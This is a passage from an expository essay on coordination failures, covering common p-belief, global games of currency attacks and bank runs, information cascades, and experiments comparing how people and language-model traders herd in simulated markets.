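Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain why this is enough. If each player does best by cooperating whenever she is at least *p* sure that the others will, then there is an equilibrium in which they all cooperate whenever the payoffs are common *p*-belief. For Ann and Ben, *p* is 0.7. Suppose a broadcast confirms that their venture is sound, and each has an independent 95% chance of hearing it. Whenever both hear it, each is 95% sure that both have. Every higher level of belief follows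 from this, so they can both stay without working through the levels one by one. They could still both leave, because common *p*-belief makes the good equilibrium possible but doesn't guarantee that they will choose it.

Uncertainty about when a message arrives is much less harmful than uncertainty about whether it does. Under the usual definition, players can gain common knowledge only if they all gain it at the same instant, so even a delay that varies by a second prevents it. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, point out that a handshake would then fail to make a deal common knowledge. They propose a definition that lets players gain it at different times. When the sender sends the message, she knows that the recipient will know its content when he receives it, he then knows that she knew this, and so on.

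Their example again involves two generals, who want to attack at sundown and need at least an hour to prepare. A messenger leaves around noon and is certain to arrive, but the journey takes between one and two hours and neither general has an accurate clock. They can't gain common knowledge in the usual sense before it is too late to prepare. They do have it in the new sense, and it is an equilibrium for one general to prepare when he sends the message and the other when he receives it. This works because the message is certain to arrive. Gonczarowski and Moses say that their definition doesn't help in the email game, where the practical benefits of common knowledge are missing too. They also offer a version based on common *p*-belief for generals who could tolerate some risk of failure.

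Computer networks can also reach agreement if failures are limited. Halpern describes machines that work in step, of which at most *t* can crash. If each machine repeatedly passes on everything it has received, those still running can all reach the same decision after *t* + 1 rounds. With one possible crash, they need two rounds even if none crashes. Without a shared clock, no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement if even one machine might crash, though randomised procedures can succeed with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

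### Would real people attack?

Most people think they would attack after a few messages in the email game. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) agrees that this would be reasonable. He imagines the generals explaining to their queen that they weren't ready because they had exchanged only seventeen messages. He thinks the argument against attacking is mistaken in assuming that the generals have common knowledge of each other's rationality. He proves that if they believe in each other's rationality only up to some finite level, however high, they can rationally attack without common belief that they will. North might think that any sensible person would attack after three messages, which would be reason enough for her to attack.

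This is a good defence of the people who attack, but it is less reassuring about perfectly rational agents, because it assumes that they have some doubt, at some level, about each other's rationality. Without that doubt, Rubinstein's conclusion still holds.

Lederman lists several experiments with similar games in which many people did attack. Strzalecki describes one that Camerer reported in 2003, in which people repeatedly played a version of the email game with randomly chosen partners. In the early rounds very few stood down, and nobody did after seeing six or more messages. But as people gained experience, they wanted more messages before they would attack, until they wanted more than the experiment allowed and coordination became impossible.

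The experiment capped the number of messages, and a known cap can leave an equilibrium in which both players attack, as in the ten-message example. So the players were probably not forced into this outcome. Strzalecki suggests that they either changed their view of how deeply others reasoned or began to reason more deeply themselves. He also notes that people have behaved differently in similar coordination games, so this one result doesn't show that experience generally makes people more cautious.

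### Does reasoning fewer steps help?

Strzalecki's model can vary the depth of reasoning while keeping the payoffs fixed. A level-0 agent doesn't reason and always attacks. A level-1 agent plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 agent plays the best response to level 1, and so on. If each general believes the other's level is exactly one below their own, North attacks only when the number of messages her computer has sent is more than half her level. With a 1% failure rate, that gives the following chances.

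| North's level | Messages her computer must send | Chance that she attacks a weak enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 96% |
| 20 | 11 | 82% |
| 100 | 51 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 501 | Less than 0.01% |

The claim that rationality makes panics worse requires that deeper reasoning make the bad outcome more frequent in an unchanged game, and here it does. This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a level-0 general attacks. If level-0 generals always stood down, all the others would too, and depth of reasoning would make no difference. The second is that each general thinks the other reasons almost as deeply as she does.

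The second assumption matters more. Suppose that agents at every level expect most others to be well below them. Strzalecki proves that there can then be a number of messages after which everyone attacks. This can hold even if some agents reason without limit, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know it. The limit is a third because, with these payoffs, an agent will attack if it is two-thirds sure that its partner will. Raising an agent's level without changing what it believes about others doesn't change its behaviour.

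An AI system that reasoned without limit could therefore still coordinate with people it believed to be shallower reasoners. Coordination is most likely to fail when such systems deal mainly with each other and all know how deeply the others reason. Replacing people with these systems could then remove the doubt about others' reasoning that had made an attack possible.

Such systems might also have remedies that the generals lack. Suppose North could commit in advance to attacking whenever the enemy was weak, whatever replies she received, and South knew this. He would then attack once he received her first message, and they would succeed 99% of the time. This supports the commitment version of the claim, although the two would have to agree on this plan before they began to depend on unreliable messages.

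Limiting how deeply agents reason would not be a dependable safeguard either. Morris and Shin warn against concluding that only "hyper-rationality" produces such results. In related games, where each player has a slightly different private signal about the fundamentals, a player on the borderline can assume that the proportion of others who will act is equally likely to take any value. This rule of thumb leads to the same choice as working through every level of belief.

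## A currency attack by speculators with slightly different information

In the email game, the generals' doubt about each other's beliefs comes from an unusual way of communicating. Such doubt can also arise in a more ordinary way, when people who study the same bank or currency reach slightly different estimates of its strength. Global games model this by giving each player a slightly different private signal of the fundamentals. Carlsson and van Damme introduced these games in 1993, starting with two players, and in 1998 Morris and Shin extended the idea to many speculators attacking a currency. Both pairs studied games that have several equilibria when everyone knows the fundamentals, and found that small differences in information leave only one.

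### An attack that needs enough attackers

A government that pegs its currency promises to keep the exchange rate fixed. Its central bank must buy the currency at that rate from anyone who wants to sell, using its reserves of foreign money. Speculators can borrow the currency, sell it, and buy it back for less if the central bank abandons the peg. The bank's reserves can cover sales by a few speculators, but perhaps not by all of them at once.

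In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning use a simple version of this game. The peg has a strength, θ, and falls if the share of speculators who attack is at least θ. Attacking costs *c* and pays 1 if the peg falls. If *c* is 0.3, a successful attack earns 0.7, a failed one loses 0.3, and staying out earns nothing. A speculator should therefore attack if she thinks the peg has more than a 30% chance of falling.

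If θ were common knowledge, there would be three cases. When θ is 0 or less, the peg falls even if nobody attacks, so everyone attacks. When θ is above 1, the peg survives even if everyone attacks, so nobody does. In between there are two equilibria, one in which everyone attacks and one in which nobody does.

Speculators who bring down a peg make a profit, so for them the attack is not a panic. But Morris and Shin describe lenders who face the same incentives and do lose. Suppose each lender to a project can pull out and get 0.7, or stay and get 1 if the project survives and nothing if it fails. The project fails if the share of lenders who pull out exceeds θ. Compared with staying, pulling out leaves a lender 0.7 better off if the project fails and 0.3 worse off if it survives. A speculator who attacks the peg stands to gain or lose the same amounts, so lenders and speculators make the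 same choices. But lenders who bring down a project that could have survived get 0.7 each instead of 1, much as Ann and Ben get 7 instead of 10.

### Narrowing the range from both ends

Now suppose nobody knows θ exactly. Each speculator has her own estimate, which is equally likely to be off by any amount up to 0.1 in either direction. Before seeing her estimate, she considers every value of θ equally likely (a flat prior). This setup and everyone's rationality are common knowledge. The speculators can then work out what to do by ruling out choices that could never make sense.

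1. A speculator whose estimate is 0.04 knows that θ is between −0.06 and 0.14. She gives a 30% chance to its being 0 or less, in which case the peg falls by itself. Anyone with a lower estimate should therefore attack, whatever she expects the others to do.
2. Everyone can work out step 1, so they all know that speculators with estimates below 0.04 will attack. If θ is 0.1, these make up 20% of all speculators, and the peg falls if only 10% attack. The same calculation shows that the peg is sure to fall at any strength up to 0.117.
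3. A speculator should now attack if she sees at least a 30% chance that θ is below 0.117, not just below 0. That is true of anyone whose estimate is below 0.157. Their attacks bring down any peg up to 0.214, which gives speculators with still higher estimates a reason to attack, and so on.

The same reasoning works downwards from the strongest pegs. A speculator whose estimate is above 1.04 is more than 70% sure that the peg would survive even if everyone attacked, so she stays out. Because speculators like her stay out, a peg with a strength just above 0.95 is also safe, which gives speculators with somewhat lower estimates a reason to stay out too.

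| Round | Peg sure to fall up to | Estimates sure to lead to an attack | Peg sure to survive above | Estimates sure to lead to staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | Below 0.04 | 1 | Above 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.117 | Below 0.157 | 0.950 | Above 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.214 | Below 0.254 | 0.908 | Above 0.948 |
| 5 | 0.419 | Below 0.459 | 0.821 | Above 0.861 |
| 10 | 0.587 | Below 0.627 | 0.748 | Above 0.788 |
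| 20 | 0.682 | Below 0.722 | 0.708 | Above 0.748 |
| Limit | 0.700 | Below 0.740 | 0.700 | Above 0.740 |

Each round closes a sixth of the remaining distance from both sides, until the two meet. This leaves a threshold strategy in which speculators attack if their estimate is below 0.74 and otherwise stay out. The peg falls if θ is below 0.7 and survives if it is above. The argument has to start from the extreme cases in which one action is always best, even though those cases may be very unlikely.

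### Where the cutoff comes from

Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in *Signaling in a Global Game*, give a short derivation of the cutoff. Suppose everyone attacks when their estimate is below some value *x*\*, and the peg then falls whenever θ is below some value θ\*. Two conditions determine these values:

- When the peg's strength is exactly θ\*, the share of speculators who attack must be just enough to bring it down. They attack if their estimates are below *x*\*, which means that their errors are below *x*\* − θ\*. So the probability of an error below *x*\* − θ\* is θ\*.
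- A speculator whose estimate is exactly *x*\* must be indifferent, so she must give the peg a probability *c* of falling. It falls if θ is below θ\*, which means that her own error is above *x*\* − θ\*. So the probability of an error above *x*\* − θ\* is *c*.

An error is either below *x*\* − θ\* or above it, so the two probabilities, θ\* and *c*, add up to 1. Therefore θ\* = 1 − *c*. When *c* is 0.3, the cutoff is 0.7.

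This answer can also be reached intuitively. A speculator right at the cutoff has no idea whether her estimate is higher or lower than most people's, so for her the share of others who attack is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that this share is at least θ is 1 − θ, so attacking is worthwhile if 1 − θ is more than *c*. In the richer 1998 model, both the share needed and the speculators' profit depend on the fundamentals, and the cutoff is where (1 − the share needed) × the profit equals the cost of attacking. Morris and Shin acknowledge that their original paper got this condition wrong and that Heinemann corrected it.

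### Sharper private information does not help

With *c* at 0.3, every peg with a strength between 0 and 0.7 falls, although it would survive if no one attacked. This range is the panic region, and it doesn't depend on the size of the errors or the shape of their distribution. If the largest possible error shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, the cutoff for estimates moves from 0.74 to 0.7004, but the peg still falls at any strength below 0.7.

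Suppose the peg's strength θ is 0.6 and every speculator knows it to within 0.001. Each then knows that the peg would easily survive an attack by half of them, yet they all attack. Each knows that the others' estimates are within 0.002 of her own, so some of them might think the strength could be 0.003 below her estimate. Those speculators might in turn think that others consider still lower values. After about 300 such steps the range includes 0, where attacking is always right. As in the email game, a possibility that nobody takes seriously in itself still determines what everyone does.

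The lenders are the kind of counterexample that could undermine the reasoning version of the claim. However precise their information becomes, short of perfection, they still cause every project in the panic region to fail. Common knowledge of θ would bring back the two equilibria, so the lenders might or might not stay.

Changing the payoffs does move the cutoff. If attacking cost 0.5 instead of 0.3, the peg would fall only when θ was below 0.5. Extra reserves also lower the cutoff, by increasing the share of speculators needed for a successful attack. Morris and Shin find that when signals are very precise, reserves help only by preventing attacks from starting.

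Some protections backfire, however. In one of Morris and Shin's examples, lenders who pull out receive collateral, and θ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The project fails if the share pulling out exceeds θ/10. A loan that pays 1 if all goes well is initially worth 0.50 without collateral, but only about 0.22 with collateral of 0.2. The collateral reduces the loss from a failure but gives everyone more reason to pull out, so failures become much more common. The loan doesn't regain its original value until the collateral reaches 0.5.

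Global games partly answer Gorton's complaint that the theory of self-fulfilling runs can't predict when runs will happen. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, point out that depositors are pessimistic about what other depositors will do precisely when fundamentals are weak. Runs should therefore follow bad news, as Gorton found they did in American history, even if many of the banks would have survived had depositors stayed. This means that a correlation between runs and weak fundamentals isn't evidence against self-fulfilling panic.

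### When everyone sees the same report

So far, each speculator has had only her own estimate. Suppose they also see a public report on the peg's strength. The report has its own error, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 0.5. When *c* is 0.3, the equations in Angeletos and Werning's paper give the following cutoffs.

| Public report of θ | Cutoff when private errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 | Cutoff when they have a standard deviation of 0.05 |
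|---|---|---|
| 1 (strong) | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 0 (weak) | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A good report makes each speculator more confident that the peg will hold and that the others think so too. When private estimates become ten times as precise, everyone relies less on the report, so it loses most of this effect and the panic region more than triples. After a bad report, better private information shrinks the region, but never below the 0.7 that would apply without a report. Better-informed agents can therefore panic more often in the same game, though the example improves only their information, not their rationality.

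Public news can also have an effect out of proportion to what it reveals about the fundamentals, because it reveals what others have heard. In a model of lenders to a troubled borrower from Morris and Shin's 2001 paper, a further decline in the fundamentals near the point of collapse increases the risk of failure about 1.66 times as fast as it would if that point were fixed. Bad news makes failure more likely and also raises the level of fundamentals at which the lenders give up.

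If the public report is precise enough, there can again be several equilibria. Angeletos and Werning state the condition in terms of the two standard deviations, σₓ for private errors and σ_z for the public one. There is only one equilibrium, whatever the report turns out to be, if

σₓ ≤ √(2π) × σ_z²

where √(2π) is about 2.5. If the public report has a standard deviation of 0.1, the private estimates need one of 0.025 or less, so they must be at least four times as precise. Suppose instead that both are 0.1 and the report puts θ at 0.6. In one equilibrium the peg then survives at practically any strength above 0, and in another it falls at practically any strength below 1.

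*Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig, 2002) shows that as both kinds of information improve, outcomes approach those under common knowledge if public errors shrink fast enough compared with private ones. The single cutoff therefore depends on most of people's knowledge being private, and does not generally arise just because they are almost perfectly informed.

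### Prices and policies as public signals

In a comment published with Morris and Shin's 2001 paper, the economist Andrew Atkeson doubted that knowledge in a market would stay private. He imagined a crowd deciding whether to riot, which is worthwhile only if enough people join in to overwhelm the police. Everyone in the crowd can see the price of an asset whose value depends on how much an insurer will have to pay for the damage. If the price accurately reflects what is about to happen, they can all infer the outcome from it and have no reason to rely on their private estimates.

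Angeletos and Werning examined a less extreme case, in which random changes in the supply of an asset prevent its price from revealing everything. Their speculators trade the asset before deciding whether to attack. The better their private information, the more of it their trades reveal through the price. Halving the standard deviation of the private errors cuts the standard deviation of the price's error to a quarter. The right-hand side of the condition above then falls to a sixteenth of its previous value, while the left-hand side falls only to a half. If private information keeps improving, the condition eventually fails and there are again several equilibria.

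They mention that before the Argentine crisis of 2001–2002, people closely watched bank deposits and the price of contracts to exchange pesos at a later date. Their model gives similar results if speculators see a rough measure of how many others are attacking. The conclusion depends on how well the price reflects the fundamentals that matter for the attack. If some of the noise in the price never goes away, very precise private information leads to a single equilibrium.

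A central bank's defence of its currency can also act as a signal. Raising interest rates makes it more expensive to borrow the currency and sell it, which increases *c*. If that were the only effect, raising *c* from 0.3 to 0.5 would save every peg with a strength between 0.5 and 0.7. But Angeletos and colleagues point out that a central bank wouldn't defend a hopelessly weak peg and wouldn't need to defend a very strong one. Raising rates therefore reveals that the peg is somewhere in the middle, and speculators can react to this in more than one way.

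In one equilibrium, speculators ignore interest rates, so the central bank never raises them and every peg below 0.7 falls as before. In others, speculators back off once rates reach a certain level. A central bank will then defend its peg if the peg is worth more to it than the defence costs, and the panic region can be much smaller. The bank can't choose between these equilibria, because what works depends on what speculators expect to work. *Coordination and Policy Traps*, an earlier version of the paper by Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, reports that in all of them weaker fundamentals make devaluation more likely and central banks use costly defences only when fundamentals are moderate.

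### How a bank's promise changes the risk of a run

Diamond and Dybvig's model doesn't determine how likely a run is, so it can't be used to work out whether people are better off with a bank. Goldstein and Pauzner, in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, solved this by making the investments risky and giving depositors slightly different private signals about them. A run then happens if and only if the fundamentals are below a single cutoff. Many of these runs are still panics, because the depositors would have stayed if they had expected the others to stay.

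The proof was harder for bank runs than for currency attacks, because bank runs lack full strategic complementarity. In Diamond's example, each new withdrawal gives others more reason to withdraw only until the bank runs out of money. After that, further withdrawals give them less reason, because they reduce each person's chance of being paid. Goldstein and Pauzner showed that their model still has only one equilibrium.

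A single cutoff makes it possible to calculate how the bank's promise affects the risk of a run. If the bank promises only what its investments would fetch in an early sale, depositors run only when selling early is best. If it promises more, some runs destroy good investments, and the more it promises, the more likely a run becomes.

The bank with 100 depositors shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose depositors care only about their average payoff and estimate, with very small errors, the expected return on each unit invested. As with the peg, the cutoff is the return at which a depositor would be indifferent if she considered every number of withdrawals by the other patient depositors equally likely.

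| Promised early payment | Depositors run if the expected return is below |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.10 | 1.60 |
| 1.28 | 2.77 |

An investment returning 2 is safe when a bank promises 1.10 but leads to a run when it promises 1.28, as Diamond's bank does.

Goldstein and Pauzner conclude that a bank should still promise somewhat more than the early-sale value, as long as it is usually best to hold the investments to maturity. A small increase gives valuable protection to people who need cash early, and the extra runs it causes happen only at banks whose investments are hardly worth keeping. But the best promise is lower than it would be if runs never happened, so depositors get less protection than in Diamond and Dybvig's good equilibrium.

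A fee for withdrawing early can also move the cutoff. In the bank-run model from Morris and Shin's 2001 paper, a fee of about 39% would prevent almost all the inefficient runs if signals were very precise. But it would take 39% from everyone who needed their money early.

### How people play

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested the theory on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. They ran 25 sessions of 15 people, each with 16 rounds of ten decisions between two options. Option A paid a guaranteed 20 in half of the rounds and 50 in the others. Option B paid an amount *Y*, between 10 and 90, if enough people chose it, and otherwise nothing. The higher *Y* was, the fewer people had to choose B for it to pay. In most sessions, it took ten of the 15 when *Y* was 40 but only five when *Y* was 60. In 13 sessions everyone saw *Y*,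 while in the other 12 each person saw a private signal of *Y* that could be off by up to 10.

Choosing A is like a depositor leaving, and choosing B is like staying. When A paid 20 and *Y* was above 20, all players would have been better off if they had all chosen B. But a player who thought each possible number of other players choosing B was equally likely would choose B only if *Y* was at least 44. When A paid 50, the two thresholds were 50 and 64.

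The students did use cutoffs, and these hardly changed within a session. When everyone saw *Y*, the cutoffs lay between the best possible one and the one global games theory predicts, so students gave up on the better outcome less often than the theory implies. They also coordinated faster and earned more than students with private signals. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), reports that cutoffs were slightly closer to the prediction when signals were private. Public information did not make outcomes less predictable, although in theory it allows several equilibria. Raising the safe payment shifted the cutoffs in the direction the theory predicts, but the theory's exact numbers were wrong.

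A later experiment contradicts the theory more directly. In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino had people play in pairs and varied the precision of their private signals. In theory, rational players should approach the risk-dominant cutoff as signals become very precise. The participants instead moved towards the efficient cutoff, so more precise private information helped them.

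Szkup and Trevino asked some participants what they expected their partners to do. Those with precise signals were too optimistic about their partners' willingness to take the risky action, and those with noisy signals were too pessimistic. People seem to have confused being sure about the fundamentals with being sure about each other. When signals were precise, this mistake left them better off than perfectly rational players would have been, but when signals were noisy, it made coordination harder. But only two people played at a time, and the bank-run experiments found that larger groups have more trouble coordinating.

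Other biases appear in related experiments. In *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, Szkup and Trevino (2025) found that people relied too heavily on private information when their payoff depended on someone else's choice, but not when they decided alone. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer showed players random signals unrelated to the payoffs. Players used the signals to coordinate when they were public and easy to notice. Closely matched private signals could have a similar effect, even though following them was not an equilibrium.

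### How much the result assumes

The elimination argument requires each speculator to be sure that the others are rational, sure that the others are sure of this about each other, and so on for many levels. Showing that pegs up to 0.69 will fall takes 24 rounds with errors of up to 0.1, and more than 2,100 with errors of up to 0.001. A reasonable objection is that nobody reasons this far or trusts others to.

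Part of the result holds even when agents reason much less. If the errors can be as large as 0.1, five rounds of reasoning are enough to guarantee the collapse of every peg up to 0.419. If the errors are at most 0.001, five rounds guarantee it only for pegs up to 0.007. Above 0.007, agents who reason no further might attack or hold back, depending on what they expect of each other, so a panic is avoidable but still possible.

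Agents can also reach the cutoff without the elimination argument by using Morris and Shin's rule of thumb, which treats the share of other agents who act as equally likely to take any value. This requires no beliefs about anyone's rationality. *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann 2024) compared the rule with the full theory in games between players with different payoffs, where the two give different answers. The rule predicted individual choices better.

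The assumption that everyone knows how the signals work is harder to defend. Global games drop the assumption that the fundamentals are common knowledge, but they still assume common knowledge of how errors in people's signals arise. Real speculators may disagree about how well informed the others are. Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem implies that without common knowledge of this kind, small differences in beliefs many levels up (beliefs about others' beliefs about others' beliefs, and so on) could make either attacking or not attacking the only rational action. In the simple attack game, the cutoff is the same for any distribution of errors, as long as everyone knows the distribution. But Morris and Shin note that in some other games the distribution affects which equilibrium remains.

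The figure of 0.7 is therefore not a reliable prediction for any real currency or bank. But the model describes consistent beliefs under which perfectly rational lenders, with almost perfect information, have no reasonable choice but to bring down a project they would all prefer to save.

The basic model also assumes that the players can't talk to each other. Morris and Shin discuss a two-player investment game in which they can. Honest talk can lead to the efficient outcome, provided that a player who doesn't plan to invest gains nothing when the other one does. If she gains even slightly, she will encourage the other to invest whatever her own plans are, so the other can't trust everything she says. Depositors are in this position, because even those about to withdraw are more likely to get their money if the others stay.

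## AI traders who can see what earlier traders did

The speculators in a global game all choose at once. In most markets, people act one after another, so later traders can learn from earlier ones. That should help them avoid mistakes, but it can also lead many rational traders in a row to make the same mistake. Language models avoided this in a trading experiment, which is the best evidence so far for the claim that AI would make markets calmer.

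### How a cascade starts

*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes investors who decide in turn whether to invest in a project that is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1. Each has a private signal, good or bad, and can see earlier investors' decisions but not their signals. Suppose each signal has a 70% chance of being right.

Angela goes first. Her signal is good, so she invests. Bob can infer her signal from her choice. If his own signal is good, he invests too. If it is bad, the two signals cancel out, and he tosses a coin. Suppose he invests.

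Claire is third, and her signal is bad. It cancels out Angela's good one, so she has only Bob's choice to go on. He would certainly have invested with a good signal but only half the time with a bad one, so his investing raises the chance that the project is good to about 57%, and Claire invests despite her bad signal. She would also have invested with a good signal, so David, who is fourth, learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as Claire and invests whatever his signal is, as does everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade.

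With these numbers, there is a 79% chance that a cascade, either to invest or to stay out, has started by Claire's turn. About a quarter of cascades are wrong. An investor who relied only on her own signal would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps each investor a little. But if a hundred investors pooled their signals, they would almost never be wrong. The outcome can also depend on the chance order of the signals. Two good signals followed by two bad ones lead everyone to invest, while the same four in reverse lead everyone to stay out. Cascades rest on so little information that a small piece of public news can break them.

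Claire would do worse on average by following her signal, but ignoring it hurts the people behind her, who never find out what she knew. Bikhchandani and Sharma point out that if she cared as much about their returns as her own, she would usually follow her bad signal to reveal it. Her choice therefore depends on her goals, and better reasoning would not change it.

### Why a moving price should stop it

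The project costs Claire the same as it cost Angela, but in a stock market each purchase tends to raise the price. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, note that seeing someone buy at $100 does little to help an investor who must now pay $101.

Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. If Angela buys, a dealer who understands the game raises the price to 70, the asset's average value given her good signal. Bob now values it at 50 if his signal is bad, so he sells, and at 84 if it is good, so he buys. If he buys, the price rises to 84. Claire, with her bad signal, values the asset at 70 and sells. Everyone follows their own signal, and the price reflects what each of them knows.

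This protection can fail if the dealer underestimates how much the traders know, as in a 1998 model by Avery and Zemsky. Suppose the dealer thinks each order has only a 14% chance of coming from someone with a signal, while traders with signals know the chance is 95%. After two purchases, the price has risen only to 58, but a trader with a bad signal values the asset at about 69, so she should ignore her signal and buy.

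### The Federal Reserve experiment

Hansen and Lee gave this game to four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. They copied the design of a 2009 experiment in which Cipriani and Guarino tested 32 finance professionals in London. Each model played 32 traders, in four sessions of eight. In each of eight rounds, every trader chose what to do if its signal turned out good and what to do if it turned out bad. A computer then picked one trader to carry out its choice, and the others saw the trade and the new price.

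In the quick-price version, the price fully reflects every trade, so traders should always follow their own signals. In the slow-price version, the dealer makes the 14% mistake, and copying can be profitable. Hansen and Lee also tried a fixed price, as in Claire's case, but they had no results from professionals for that version.

| Choice | People, quick price | Models, quick price | People, slow price | Models, slow price |
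|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal, good or bad | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, not trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Never trade | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

With a fixed price, the models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time. They never copied the majority in any version.

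People rarely did so either. Those who made the same trade whatever their signal were often trading against the majority, and Hansen and Lee estimate that people copied the majority in only about 5% of decisions with the quick price and 6% with the slow one. Much of the gap between people and models comes from people who chose not to trade. The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. With the quick price, Llama followed its own signal 98% of the time, but Claude 3.5 only 37%.

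### Why the models did not copy

In one slow-price session, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 wrote that with a bad signal the asset was worth 30, so it would sell. That would be correct for a trader who had seen no trades. Given the earlier trades, though, the asset was worth about 83 on average, so the profitable choice was to buy.

In the slow-price version, the two Claude models valued the asset from the signal alone in about 99% of their explanations. A model's explanation may not match how it reached its decision, but valuing the asset this way fits the models' choices and accounts for their bets against the crowd. After a series of sales pushed the price down to 16, two traders bought despite a bad signal, and one explained that the asset was still worth 30.

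Copying was the profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions with the slow price, but the models never copied in those cases. A rational agent in the game-theoretic sense would have used the trading history. The experiment is good evidence that these models herd less than people, but it does not support the claim that they do so by reasoning well, because they avoided herding by ignoring useful information.

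Hansen and Lee then changed this by telling the models outright, at the relevant moments, that following the herd was optimal. With this instruction and the slow price, the models copied the majority in 47% of decisions. Claude 3.5 and Llama did so 75% of the time, Claude 3.7 40% of the time, and Nova Pro never. The average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15. Asking the models to act as profit-maximising traders or perfectly rational agents made little difference, and neither did raising the stakes to a million pounds per point.

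Those figures need some caution because Hansen and Lee may have told the models to copy too soon. For three of the models, they count copying as optimal in seven of every eight rounds, which must include the second. But by their own formulas, a single purchase raises the price to 54, while a trader with a bad signal values the asset at 49 and should still sell rather than copy the purchase.

Their simulations of longer markets suggest that if all traders follow their own signals, the price settles at the asset's true value. If they all maximise expected profit, the price usually gets there faster, but a few wrong signals at the start can set off a cascade that leaves it far away. In simulated markets that imitated the instructed models, three-quarters of prices ended within 0.13 of the true value after 100 rounds, but the worst was off by 99.99. Mispricing is not the same as a panic, but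 this is some evidence that rationality can make matters worse, because agents who are better at maximising profit produce larger errors on average in the same game.

### Red for good news

The models had also picked up some human associations with colors. The original signals were white for good and blue for bad. Changing them to green for good and red for bad hardly mattered. But when red meant good and green meant bad, the share of slow-price decisions that followed the signal fell from 98.5% to 50.8%. In a quarter of decisions, the models bought on the bad signal and sold on the good one.

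Claude 3.5 made all of those errors. Llama sometimes bought whatever the signal, and was once willing to pay 99 after a bad one. Nova Pro mostly coped, and Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, behaved much the same whatever the colours. This gives some support to the emotion version of the claim, according to which capable AI should be free of such habits. But the results also mean that a model can look perfectly logical until it receives information in an unfamiliar form.

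### Would it carry over to real markets?

Haoyang Liu of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who discussed Hansen and Lee's paper at a conference, accepted that the models herded less in the experiment but questioned how far the result applies outside it. He noted that the human results date from before 2009 and that in practice people and AI will often decide together. He also wondered whether the finance professionals who help train models had taught them not to herd. The models' explanations suggest instead that they leave the other traders out of their calculations, but in either case different training could change the behaviour.

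Liu's most serious question is what would count as private information for an AI when almost everything it can read is public. In the experiment, each trader's signal can be wrong independently of the others, so errors tend to cancel out. Models that read the same news could all make the same error without copying each other. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that model traders kept prices near their true value until all of them read the same false commentary.

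Real fund managers also have reasons to copy each other that the models lacked. A manager who is unsure of her ability may imitate a colleague because, if both are wrong, her employer is more likely to blame bad luck. An AI might face the same incentive if its fund judges it against rivals.

The four models are also old now. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found much more herding. In turn, each agent chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some groups could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and one group could not.

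Every model's recommendations shifted when it saw the counts. When the songs were in random order, the average shift was about nine times as large as in an earlier experiment with people, and when the most popular songs came first, it was about four times as large. In 15 of the 16 human groups, popularity moved closer to people's independent tastes over time, but the models showed no such consistent correction.

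However, more capable models herded less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when the most popular songs came first. This supports the optimistic claim more directly than Hansen and Lee's average does, because it compares models of different ability. The comparison with people is less certain, because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics. The agents also earned nothing for a good choice, so it is impossible to say whether following the crowd was irrational. The crowd may have had more influence on them than on Hansen and Lee's traders because the traders could calculate a value from a signal of known accuracy, and agents judging lyrics had nothing so definite.

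Not all position papers and experiments on other tasks find that capability helps. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that when agents assessed applications in sequence, large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier error. The paper attributes this partly to more capable models writing more persuasive justifications. Hansen and Lee's traders saw only each other's trades, not justifications for them.

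### Why a bank run is different

In the trading game, other people's trades can change what a trader believes and the price she pays, but the asset is worth 0 or 100 regardless. In a bank run, other people's withdrawals reduce what is left for each remaining depositor. Devenow and Welch treat these as separate causes of rational herding, and Bikhchandani and Sharma leave bank runs out of their survey because of this difference.

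The depositors at Diamond's bank already know that its investments are sound, so they learn nothing about them from other people's withdrawals. They still do better by joining a run than by waiting. So even an agent that never treated other people's choices as evidence would withdraw if it expected the others to.

A bank also lacks the changing price that discourages copying in a market. A trader who sells after many others gets less for the asset, which gives her a reason to keep it. A bank pays the same amount until it runs out of money, so its depositors have no such reason to leave their money in.

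Real runs can combine both effects, since a queue may be a sign that the bank is in trouble while the withdrawals also drain its cash. Hansen and Lee give withdrawals from an insolvent bank as an example of justified herding. Agents that did not treat the queue as evidence might be less likely to start a run on a sound bank over a false rumour, but they would still have good reason to withdraw once enough others had.

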